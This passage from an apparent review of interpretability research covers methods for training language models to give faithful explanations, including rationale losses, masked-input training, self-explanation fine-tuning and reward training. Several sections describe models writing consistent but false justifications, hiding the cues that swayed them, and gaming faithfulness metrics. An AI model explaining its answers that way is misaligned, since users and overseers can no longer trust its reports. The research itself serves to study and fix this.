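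However, deleting the highlighted sentences still left most predictions unchanged. Atanasova and colleagues note that texts in FEVER and Movies often contain several pieces of evidence, any of which may be enough. They also suspect that the models use shortcuts. When they gave the FEVER model only the claim, its F1 score was still 75.6, compared with 89.3 on the whole input. The claim stays in place when the evidence is deleted, so many of these predictions could not have changed, whichever sentences were deleted. The reward lowered the claim-only score slightly, to 73.4.

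Repeated evidence is a particular problem for a loss term that pushes predictions on the text outside the highlight toward uniform. Take a review that reads "The lead actor is superb. The music is wonderful." If the highlight can hold only one sentence and contains the first, the term trains the model to be undecided about "The music is wonderful." If that sentence is the only evidence in another review, the task loss trains the model to call it positive. The term therefore penalises a correct highlight and trains the model to ignore real evidence.

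A uniform prediction can also be the wrong target when classes are unbalanced. If nine comments in ten are harmless, a classifier that sees no evidence of an attack should give "harmless" a probability of about 0.9. Pushing it toward 0.5 would make it treat missing words as a sign of an attack. Developers could use the class frequencies as the target instead and let the highlight grow until it includes all the evidence.

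Atanasova and colleagues also tried their reward without human marks. Adding the reward lowered agreement with people on FEVER (from 56 to 52 out of 100) and MultiRC (from 35 to 24) but raised it on Movies (from 50 to 65). They conclude that models need human marks to make "the right predictions for the right reasons". That is reasonable if the goal is to find reasons people would accept, but it leaves open whether the reward alone can produce faithful highlights, because the scores in the table all come from models that also learned from human marks.

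### REFER and UNIREX

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini avoid a fixed uniform target. They compare the model's task losses on the three versions of the text, and use a margin m to stop the pressure once the difference is large enough:

sufficiency loss = max(−m, loss on rationale − loss on full text) + m

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, loss on full text − loss without rationale) + m

In the review example, the task loss is 0.105 on the full text, 0.223 on the rationale alone and 0.511 on the text without the rationale. With m at 0.5, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.105 − 0.511 + 0.5, or about 0.095. It reaches zero when removing the rationale raises the task loss by 0.5, which lowers the probability of "positive" to about 0.55. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a task loss of 0.693, which is 0.588 more than on the full text, so a margin above 0.588 would push the model to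 favour the wrong label when the rationale is removed.

In REFER, a separate network scores the words and keeps a set percentage of them. Because each word is either kept or dropped, REFER has to estimate the gradient. It nudges the scores in proportion to the loss and compares the words selected before and after. This lets both networks learn from the same losses.

The margins come from UNIREX, a 2022 method by Aaron Chan and colleagues that also trains a classifier and a word scorer for accuracy, faithfulness and agreement with people. In one version the two share an encoder, and in another they are separate. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compare both methods with *Integrated Gradients*, an attribution method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Applied to an ordinary classifier, it needs no special training. These are the results on e-SNLI, where low sufficiency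 and high comprehensiveness are good:

| Method | Trained on human marks | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.414 | 0.308 | 90.8 |
| FRESH | No | 0.000 | 0.120 | 72.9 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | Yes | 0.356 | 0.353 | 90.6 |
| REFER, faithfulness losses only | No | 0.000 | 0.305 | 90.7 |
| REFER, all losses | Yes | 0.040 | 0.309 | 91.1 |

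Without any human-marked rationales, REFER keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and gets perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is no better than that of Integrated Gradients. On the commonsense questions of CoS-E, sufficiency again improved, from 0.378 to 0.000, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.216 to 0.280, while accuracy hardly changed.

The objectives can also conflict. On CoS-E, UNIREX with a shared encoder had the highest comprehensiveness of all the methods (0.390), but its sufficiency (0.424) was worse than that of Integrated Gradients.

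Perfect sufficiency could mean that REFER found the words the classifier relies on, or that the classifier learned to give its usual answer when it sees only the kept words. The training losses and the evaluation remove words in the same way, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The *Goodhart's Law* paper used a purpose-built detector to show that a model that treats incomplete texts as a special case can make even random highlights look comprehensive.

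A simple check is to score random highlights of the same length as the chosen ones, before and after training. If the random highlights' scores improve almost as much, training has mostly changed how the model responds to missing words. A useful second check is to insert a word that changes the answer, which the highlight should then include.

REFER's highlights were less sufficient when the model was wrong. For the version trained with human marks, sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.049 on correct predictions and 0.157 on incorrect ones. Atanasova and colleagues likewise found that their reward helped little with wrong predictions. REFER's gap may be partly due to its losses, which use the correct label. When the model predicts a different label, they don't train the highlight to support that prediction. The divergence in the combined loss compares the model with itself, so it also applies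 when the prediction is wrong. That seems preferable, since users often want an explanation because an answer looks wrong.

### Penalising attribution scores

CREX, the method Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduce in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, includes an L1 penalty on attribution scores. It scores a passage by how much a class's probability falls when the passage is deleted. For long reviews, CREX deletes one sentence at a time. For shorter texts, it deletes phrases and averages over all those that contain a given word, because deleting single words is more likely to produce odd inputs.

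If experts have marked words in a text, CREX penalises only the scores of the unmarked words, and a further term discourages confident predictions when the marked words are removed. It penalises every score if the text is unmarked. Du and colleagues justify this by arguing that simpler explanations are more credible, since many small influences are hard to disentangle.

They tested the unmarked case with a convolutional network, an older and much smaller kind of classifier than today's language models. It learned from 1,500 film reviews and then classified reviews from two other collections:

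| Training | Distance from expert marks | Accuracy on Kaggle reviews | Accuracy on Polarity sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.86 | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| L1 penalty, no marks | 2.58 | 75.7% | 61.4% |
| CREX with marks | 2.24 | 78.4% | 63.2% |

The penalty alone gave roughly a third of the accuracy gain that the marks gave. The gains are small and averaged over three runs, so they may partly be noise. The "distance" is a divergence between the attribution scores and the expert marks, so it measures plausibility. Du and colleagues call a model credible when it agrees with experts, and their results don't show whether shorter explanations are more faithful.

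An L1 penalty doesn't always favour short explanations. It is the same for one score of 0.30 as for ten scores of 0.03, so explanations become shorter only if the weakly used words contribute too little to accuracy to justify the penalty they add. With scores based on deletion, the penalty can even encourage a model to rely on more words. A model that recognises praise from "superb" alone receives the full penalty. If it can recognise praise from either "superb" or "wonderful", deleting one of them doesn't change its output, so both scores are zero and so is the penalty.

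The penalty can also make the scores sparse without making the highlight accurate. Suppose a classifier combines twenty weak clues. Training might change it to use three strong ones, and a three-word highlight would then be accurate. But if training only makes the classifier less sensitive to deleting any single clue, the highlight may leave out most of the evidence. Deleting low-scoring words in groups would help distinguish the two cases, because their combined effect should be small if the highlight is complete.

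Xie and colleagues (2024) regularise attention instead, in Electra, GPT-2 and Llama-2. Attention weights take little extra compute to obtain because the model already calculates them. But Ferreira and colleagues found with human marks that a loss on one layer's attention can change that layer while leaving most of the computation unchanged. Developers should therefore check such a method with attribution scores that the loss didn't use.

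### Making a written explanation depend on the label

An entropy term can also shape free-text explanations. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, train one T5 model to predict labels and another to explain a given label. They noticed that the second model might write much the same explanation whatever the label was. Their *masked label regularisation* hides the label and trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about each word of the explanation:

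explanation loss = −ln(probability of the reference explanation) − λ × (entropy per word when the label is hidden)

The model thus has to see the label before it can write a confident explanation. The two models then produce training data for a third, which writes a label followed by an explanation. The process starts with 100 human-written explanations per class but needs no token-level labels.

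To test the third model, Veerubhotla and colleagues changed its label and let it continue with an explanation. A text passed if every possible label produced a different explanation. Training with the entropy term raised the average pass rate on three datasets from 78.4% to 88.7%. The largest gain was on ComVE, from 54.8% to 74.7%.

However, the explanations were hardly more informative. Veerubhotla and colleagues measured simulatability, or how much the explanations helped another model guess the predicted label. The average benefit rose from 7.6 to 7.9 points, and on e-SNLI it fell from 6.0 to 4.5. Even these small benefits may be inflated, because their version of the measure doesn't correct for leakage.

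These results fit together if the entropy term teaches the model to adapt its wording to the label without teaching it to report what led to that label. "The review is positive because it praises the film" and "The review is negative because it criticises the film" are different explanations, and each depends on its label. Neither says which words mattered. Veerubhotla and colleagues also give an example in which the model writes a false reason for a wrong label, and they consider this desirable because it shows the dependence. It does make explanations consistent with the answer, which is worth having, but a model can write a consistent justification for an answer that it reached in another way. (Methods that change the written reasoning to see whether the *answer* follows test the opposite direction.)

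### Training on masked inputs

Every loss based on removing words assumes that the model's output on the remaining text is meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in its definition of a faithful attribution, which has two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution scores predict, within a chosen tolerance, how altering the input will change the output. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input usually violates validity, because the model wasn't trained on such fragments.

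Their score for a token is the fall in the output's *logit*, the raw score that the model later converts to a probability, when a mask replaces that token. Suppose masking "lead" lowers the logit for "positive" by 0.2 and masking "superb" lowers it by 1.8. Adding the scores gives a predicted fall of 2.0 when both are masked. With a tolerance of 0.5, the scores agree with the model if the actual fall is 2.3, but not if it is 3.0. Agreement is automatic when only one token is masked, because the score was defined as that change, so the condition is informative only for other changes, such as masking several words at once.

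To satisfy validity, developers can fine-tune the model on texts with masked words, as Madsen and colleagues did in 2024. The newer work applies this approach from the start of training in Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*, which learns by restoring masked text. The standard training procedure for such models picks a masking rate between 0 and 100%, masks each token with that probability, and trains the model to recover the original tokens. Partly masked sentences are therefore normal input for the model, and it learns that a mask means "no information here".

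Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens before post-training, and reports average benchmark results within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Although the company evaluated its own model, the results suggest that the approach is practical well beyond BERT-sized classifiers. They are weaker evidence about the token scores, because the measures that improved as the models grew, such as how accurately a model predicts which concepts a text contains, concern the human-readable concepts that Guide Labs also built into the models.

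Validity also leaves some problems unsolved. A model trained to restore missing words will guess them from context. In "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is ___", the word "but" already suggests praise, so masking "superb" may change the prediction very little, even if the model relies heavily on that word when it is present. The score measures what "superb" adds to the rest of the sentence, which is sensible to measure but is not all that people mean by importance.

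A model trained on masked texts may still process them differently from complete texts. It could learn a separate method for each and perform well on both. Random masking trains the model to predict as well as it can from the remaining words. A uniformity penalty instead trains it to output a uniform distribution when the highlighted words are missing, which is the output a comprehensiveness test then checks for. Both procedures arguably satisfy validity as Madsen and colleagues define it, since they train on the altered inputs, but the test is more convincing after random masking. A cautious developer would start with random masking, measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and add a uniformity penalty only if the highlights are still poor.

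### Passes and weights

A training step with both removal terms takes about three forward passes, on the full text, the rationale and the remainder. Each pass also needs gradients, so training takes roughly three times as long. Masking words instead of deleting them doesn't reduce this time, because every version keeps its original length. An L1 penalty on deletion scores needs more passes, one for the full text and one for each deleted sentence, so a review of 40 sentences needs 41. Random masking needs the least compute, because a masked text can take the place of a complete one.

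This overhead is minor for a small classifier but substantial for a model with billions of parameters. All of these methods also require access to the model's weights, so developers can't apply them to a model available to them only through a company's interface. After training, the model still answers in a single pass, though producing the highlight may require additional computation.

The weights in the loss need tuning for each task. Bhat et al. and Atanasova et al. simply add their terms, whereas Veerubhotla et al. multiply their entropy term by 0.0001 and Du et al. multiply their L1 penalty by 0.00001. These weights don't transfer between methods, because a sum over hundreds of words and an average over a few classes have very different sizes. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried nine combinations of weights for faithfulness and human agreement, and also tuned the share of words to keep.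 If training with each combination takes three times the compute of an ordinary run, trying all nine takes as much as 27 ordinary runs.

Choosing the weights by sufficiency score would favour the setting that best taught the model to handle fragments, even if the highlights did not improve. It is safer to compare settings with an insertion test on separate texts and to discard any that noticeably lower accuracy on complete texts.

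## Fine-tuning on explanations built from the model's own behaviour

Penalties on the output distribution produce highlights, but many users want the model to explain its answer in words. Developers can train a model to do this without human-written explanations by running experiments on it, writing down the results, and fine-tuning it to state them. Reinforcement learning can use the same experiments to compute rewards. Building the labels requires only running the model, so the method also works on a commercial model if the company sells fine-tuning.

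### Blanking out one word at a time

Doi and colleagues build their labels from the simplest possible experiment, blanking out one word at a time. A word's score is the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is in effect the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. A marker reading REDACTED takes the word's place, which keeps the grammar intact. Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative with a probability of 0.92:

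| Word blanked out | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| waking | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| up | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| early | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The highest-scoring word, "hate", determines the training target for three styles of explanation. In the *attribution* style, the model names the word. In the *redaction* style, it rewrites the sentence with the marker in place of "hate". In the *counterfactual* style, it changes one word so that the prediction should flip, as in "I love waking up early". To find the new word, Doi and colleagues ask the model for one that fits its second most probable class.

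They trained two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions, on 50,000 such explanations for each task and style. They mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training so that the model wouldn't forget its other skills. The tasks were the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), sentence pairs (SNLI) and the topics of news headlines (AG News). To test an explanation, they edited the text as it indicated and ran the model again in a fresh session. The explanation passed if the predicted class changed. The table shows the share that passed before and after training:

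| Style | Model | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 7B | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| Attribution | 13B | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 7B | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| Redaction | 13B | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
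| Counterfactual | 13B | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

The test is strict, so a pass rate of 0.255 is better than it looks. In the example, blanking out "hate" leaves "negative" at 0.55, so the explanation fails even though it names the most influential word. Only 30% of the 13B model's own attribution targets for tweets passed. With two classes, if any single word can flip the prediction, the highest-scoring word will, so no one-word explanation could have passed more often on those texts. The trained model came fairly close to that limit, although it was tested on other tweets and training had changed it. Training on correct class labels instead of explanations left the pass rate at 0.141.

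Three of the eighteen scores fell, but two of those falls mean little because the scores before and after training cover very different sets of texts. The test leaves out explanations that break the format, such as a redaction of two words, and the 13B model broke it far less often after training. On the 4,998 sentence pairs, its valid redactions rose from 685 to 4,983 while their score fell from 0.317 to 0.306, and its valid counterfactuals rose from 536 to 4,874. The improvement on tweets is also larger than it looks, because the share of all test tweets with a valid and successful counterfactual rose from 6.5% to 54%.

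The fall for the 7B model on headlines is harder to dismiss, since most of its attributions were valid both times. Its accuracy on headlines also dropped, from 75% to 53%, and the 13B model's dropped from 82% to 60% after the same kind of training. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Their training loss covers only the explanations, so nothing directly keeps the classifications from changing. The 13B model's explanations improved anyway, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always make explanations worse, but developers should check whether accuracy has dropped.

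### How far one-word training carries over

Training on one style raised scores on the others. After learning to name the decisive word in a tweet, the 13B model also did better at redacting tweets and at rewriting them to flip the prediction. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a broader ability to explain. That would be important because developers wouldn't need training data for every way a user might ask for an explanation.

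However, part of this evidence is weak because it rests on few valid answers. The model trained on attribution wrote valid one-word redactions for only 175 of 5,000 tweets. The model trained on redaction wrote 96 valid counterfactuals for tweets and 30 for headlines. These texts may be unusually easy. The transfer from attribution to counterfactuals on tweets is better supported, with 1,069 valid answers after training and 1,072 before.

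Attribution also transferred best to new tasks. Training on tweets raised the 13B model's score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines. In its successful explanations, the model often named "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, so it wasn't just repeating a list of emotional words. Redaction and counterfactuals didn't transfer reliably.

Building the data for the 13B model took 30 GPU-hours and training took 13, so the method needs little compute. Its main weakness is that it assumes one word caused the prediction. If two words are each enough for the prediction, both score near zero, as with other deletion scores, so the training target may be an irrelevant word that happened to score slightly higher. Testing every pair of words would catch this, but a 100-word text has 4,950 pairs, and some predictions depend on three words or on no particular word.

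### Reporting several causes at once

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to report several causes of their behaviour, with a number for each. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional buyers. One buyer, Macbeth, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, determined his choices. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

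The researchers then asked each model to make new choices on Macbeth's behalf and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily it weighed each attribute. In separate sessions, they asked the model to report those weights. Before any training in reporting weights, the reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have relied on common sense to do this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the original models guessed the same weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

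Fine-tuning on the correct weights for half of the buyers raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80. They also tested the models on buyers who hadn't appeared in the first round of training, so the models had to rely on what they had already learned about such a person's preferences. For these buyers, training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

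That last result is the most useful, since nobody deliberately instils most of a model's preferences. But it is also the one where common sense could help the models report their preferences accurately. A model that assumes people like high ceilings will choose accordingly and report a large weight for ceilings, without examining how it makes choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting.

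### Investigating behaviour that nobody planted

Both methods require the developer to know in advance what kind of cause to look for. *CHIVE*, a system that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, uses a language model as an investigator to look for causes in ordinary conversations. It has four steps:

1. The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
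2. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit the target model writes a new batch of responses, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards weak cases.

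In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The original names evidently misled it about the range.

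In this case, the model gave the right range about 13% of the time with both original names, 83% when the investigator replaced only "max", and 93% when the investigator replaced only "min". The error depended mostly on the two names together, so a one-word explanation that cited "max" would leave out half of the cause.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The system drops claims where the change fell between 15 and 50, because chance could easily put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues save money by measuring each rate from 10 responses instead of 30. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 10 has a standard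 deviation of about 22 points, compared with about 13 for batches of 30, so some of the training labels must be wrong.

An investigation costs about $1.90 for test data and $0.90 for training data, excluding the cost of running the target model. The 28,330 training investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000. Using Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator costs less than a tenth as much. A weaker investigator may find less interesting behaviour, but the labels remain valid because they come from measured rates rather than the investigator's judgement.

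### Predicting an edit's effect is easier than explaining

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on this material in two ways. In the first, the model is given its own earlier response and one of the claims, and answers "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so its training data didn't depend on a more capable model.

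They then tested both models on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user asks who is in the wrong in a personal dispute and gives an opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model has to predict whether its answer would change without the cue. Half of the 300 cases in each test were influential. Each cell gives the share of influential cues that the model called influential, followed by the share of the other cues that it wrongly called influential:

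| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 0.19 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.03 |

The last column shows how well Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversation as an outsider. The small model went from almost always answering "yes" to distinguishing the two kinds of cue, very well in the first test and moderately well in the second. The large model still answered "yes" too rarely. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its answers did, so a lower threshold for "yes" would probably help.

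The benefits of training also carried over to new investigations, including ones based on simulated conversations from PETRI, a tool that tests how models behave in risky situations. Both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. This transfer is broader than in earlier work, which mostly showed transfer from one kind of cue to another. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens, so the predictions have little practical use in themselves.

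An explanation that reveals a cause the user hadn't thought of would be more useful. In their second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues therefore asked the model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to answer with the investigator's findings. The target text listed the causes, the rejected hypotheses and the measured effect of each edit.

The results were much weaker. After this training, Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to mention cues but not to distinguish the ones that affected its answer. The Counterfactual Test, which covers only cues that changed the answer, would have recorded an improvement from 1% to 84%. The larger model partly learned to make this distinction, and its accuracy over both tests rose from 59% to 68%,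 compared with 64% for Opus 4.8.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to five simulators, which had to predict the effects of edits in new investigations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than when they saw only the conversation. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong.

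*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations from all 18 of its models helped simulators, but those models were explaining ordinary decisions about structured records. *CHIVE* selects odd behaviour and mistakes, which are probably harder to explain. The format of the training targets may also do harm, because they include rates such as "about 97%" that the investigator obtained by experiment. A model that learns to write such numbers without running the experiments will sound as if it has evidence when it is guessing. The same training is worth trying with the numbers removed.

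A yes-or-no question is easier for a model than writing an explanation because the question names a possible cause, which the model would otherwise have to find itself. For now, a developer could have another model list possible causes, ask the trained model about each one, and then test the most likely candidates by editing the prompt.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

A model has *privileged access* to the causes of its behaviour if it has information about them that an outside observer lacks. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them. If the model described by the data makes better predictions, it presumably has privileged access.

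Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this test on three kinds of explanation. One concerns cues. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, removed it, and trained an explainer to predict whether the answer would change and to what. Another concerns *activation patching*, where researchers replace some of a model's internal activations with those from a different input. While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", for example, they insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether it now answers "Italy". The explainer has to predict the result. The table shows how often the explainers got the whole prediction right:

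| Prediction | Model explained | Same model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

Training made by far the largest difference, and about 12,600 examples were enough for the hint task. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about two thirds. Each model also explained its own behaviour better than the other model could explain it.

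The remaining kind of explanation describes a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers and describes it in words. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of descriptions mostly written by language models. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. But Llama-3-8B, an older close relative, scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 if it started with a good translation of the smaller model's activations into its own. The advantage on features therefore seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model.

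Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on *CHIVE* claims with the same two model families. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself or about the other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model needs more training data before the effect appears on such varied material.

The hint task may also offer a model a shortcut. To predict its answer without the hint, it can answer the question while ignoring the hint. This works less well for a different model, which would often give a different answer. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B's lead over Llama was 25 points for the whole prediction but 16.5 points (on an F1 scale) for whether the answer would change. A model can't easily use the same shortcut to predict how often an edited prompt would lead to a certain mistake over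 many long responses. If this is right, models may have privileged access to what they would answer without having much access to why.

If another model can learn the causes of a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can, developers can train a separate explainer and leave the original unchanged. This avoids any loss of accuracy like the one in the study by Doi and colleagues. If the model has privileged access to those causes, training it to explain itself is worth that risk.

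### When the labels go out of date

Li and colleagues accept that their labels describe the model as it was before training. They fine-tune a copy of the model to explain the original, which stays fixed. This works if developers keep using the original to answer questions, but if a single model both answers and explains, its explanations need to fit its current behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens to explanations when the behaviour changes but the labels don't. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a cue would change its answers, and added a penalty for changes in its ordinary behaviour:

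total loss = −ln(probability of the correct explanation) + λ × divergence between the original and current answers

Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the label is "the answer would change to B". During training, the model drifts to answering B in both cases. A model that has only memorised the labels will still predict a change, while one whose explanations follow its behaviour will predict that the answer stays the same.

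With λ at 1, the explanations fitted the current model better than the original, even though every label came from the original. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints on multiple-choice questions and 82% for judgements of personal disputes, but only 63% for refusals of requests from users in different roles. With λ at 0, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better. A λ of about 0.005 was enough to prevent this on the multiple-choice questions.

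Guo and colleagues also patched activations to see whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal processing. Patches that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can draw on the computation behind an answer. But it comes from the hint task, where the model may only need to work out its own answer again. Guo and colleagues don't claim that models have complete access to their internal processes.

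Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on ordinary conversations while training Qwen3-8B on *CHIVE* claims. The penalty kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged and preserved its ability to reason before answering, which training without the penalty had damaged. The predictions didn't get more accurate. But the test claims described the original model, so they couldn't show whether the explanations would have changed if the model's behaviour had.

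Such a penalty is therefore a sensible default for anyone training one model both to answer and to explain. Developers should train on the explanations last, so that later changes to the model don't make the labels obsolete. They should also rerun a few hundred of the experiments on the finished model and compare its explanations with the new results, because a score against the old labels can rise even as the explanations become less faithful to the model's current behaviour.

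## Rewarding explanations that predict what the model does

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on written explanations, and the models learned to describe the effects of edits confidently but often wrongly. Reinforcement learning doesn't give the model any text to copy, so the model can explain its answers in its own words.

Three systems from 2026 compute the score by comparing an explanation with the model's answers to changed or related inputs. Cheah and colleagues reward explanations the model writes after its answer, while Hase and Potts reward the chain of thought that comes before it. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards general rules, such as a description of the requests the model refuses.

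### Sixteen explanations of the same answer

Cheah and colleagues insert something into a question, either a random adjective or adverb or an opinion such as "My colleague thinks the answer is B". After answering the changed question, the model sees it again together with its answer and writes sixteen explanations, each of which earns 1 if mention and influence agree and 0 otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that updates the model, compares each explanation with the others for the same prompt:

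advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose inserting "secretly" changed the model's answer about why Jordan stayed late, and four of the sixteen explanations mention the word. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those four get an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. Training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. If none of the sixteen mention the word, every reward and advantage is 0, so these explanations provide no training signal. This can slow training, because untrained models seldom mention the opinions that sway them.

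For comparison, Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the same models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the true influence rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. But when the fine-tuned models had to explain an answer, they still failed to mention the influences they could now detect. Reward training taught the models to mention influential insertions selectively, which requires both detecting an influence and reporting it. It also slightly improved their yes-or-no predictions.

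The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after reward training. The familiar datasets are e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. The new ones are ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
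| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.664 and 0.607 for both kinds of training, but its appendix shows that they come from reward training. The appendix's supervised scores for Llama are hard to use, because the rows for random words and opinions appear to be swapped.)

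Half of the insertions are influential. If the explanations also mention about half of the insertions, a Phi-CCT of 0.664 means that mention and influence match about 83% of the time. That is a large improvement, but on new datasets the scores for random words stayed close to zero, and only Qwen's explanations of opinions did as well as on familiar datasets.

Opinions may be easier because they allow a shortcut. Each opinion recommends a wrong answer, and the model sees its own answer before explaining it. When the two match, the model probably followed the recommendation, so it could score well by mentioning the colleague in those cases. An outsider could make the same guess without knowing anything about the model. Random words don't recommend an answer, so they don't allow this shortcut.

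This would help explain why training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. Models trained on random words scored only 0.057 (Llama) and 0.069 (Qwen) on opinions. When trained on opinions and tested on random words, Llama improved from 0.048 to 0.178 and Qwen didn't improve. The main text reports the 0.178 as transfer from random words to opinions, but the appendix shows the reverse. Either way, the effect is small and limited to Llama.

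### What counts as a mention

The reward depends on whether a program finds the inserted word, or a variant of it, in the explanation. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B has to say whether a description of a cyclist riding down a road implies that he is fixing his bike. It answers "no", but switches to "maybe" when the prompt adds that a colleague chose "maybe". After reward training, the model still argues in its explanation that the text doesn't settle the question, then adds that the colleague's answer is correct.

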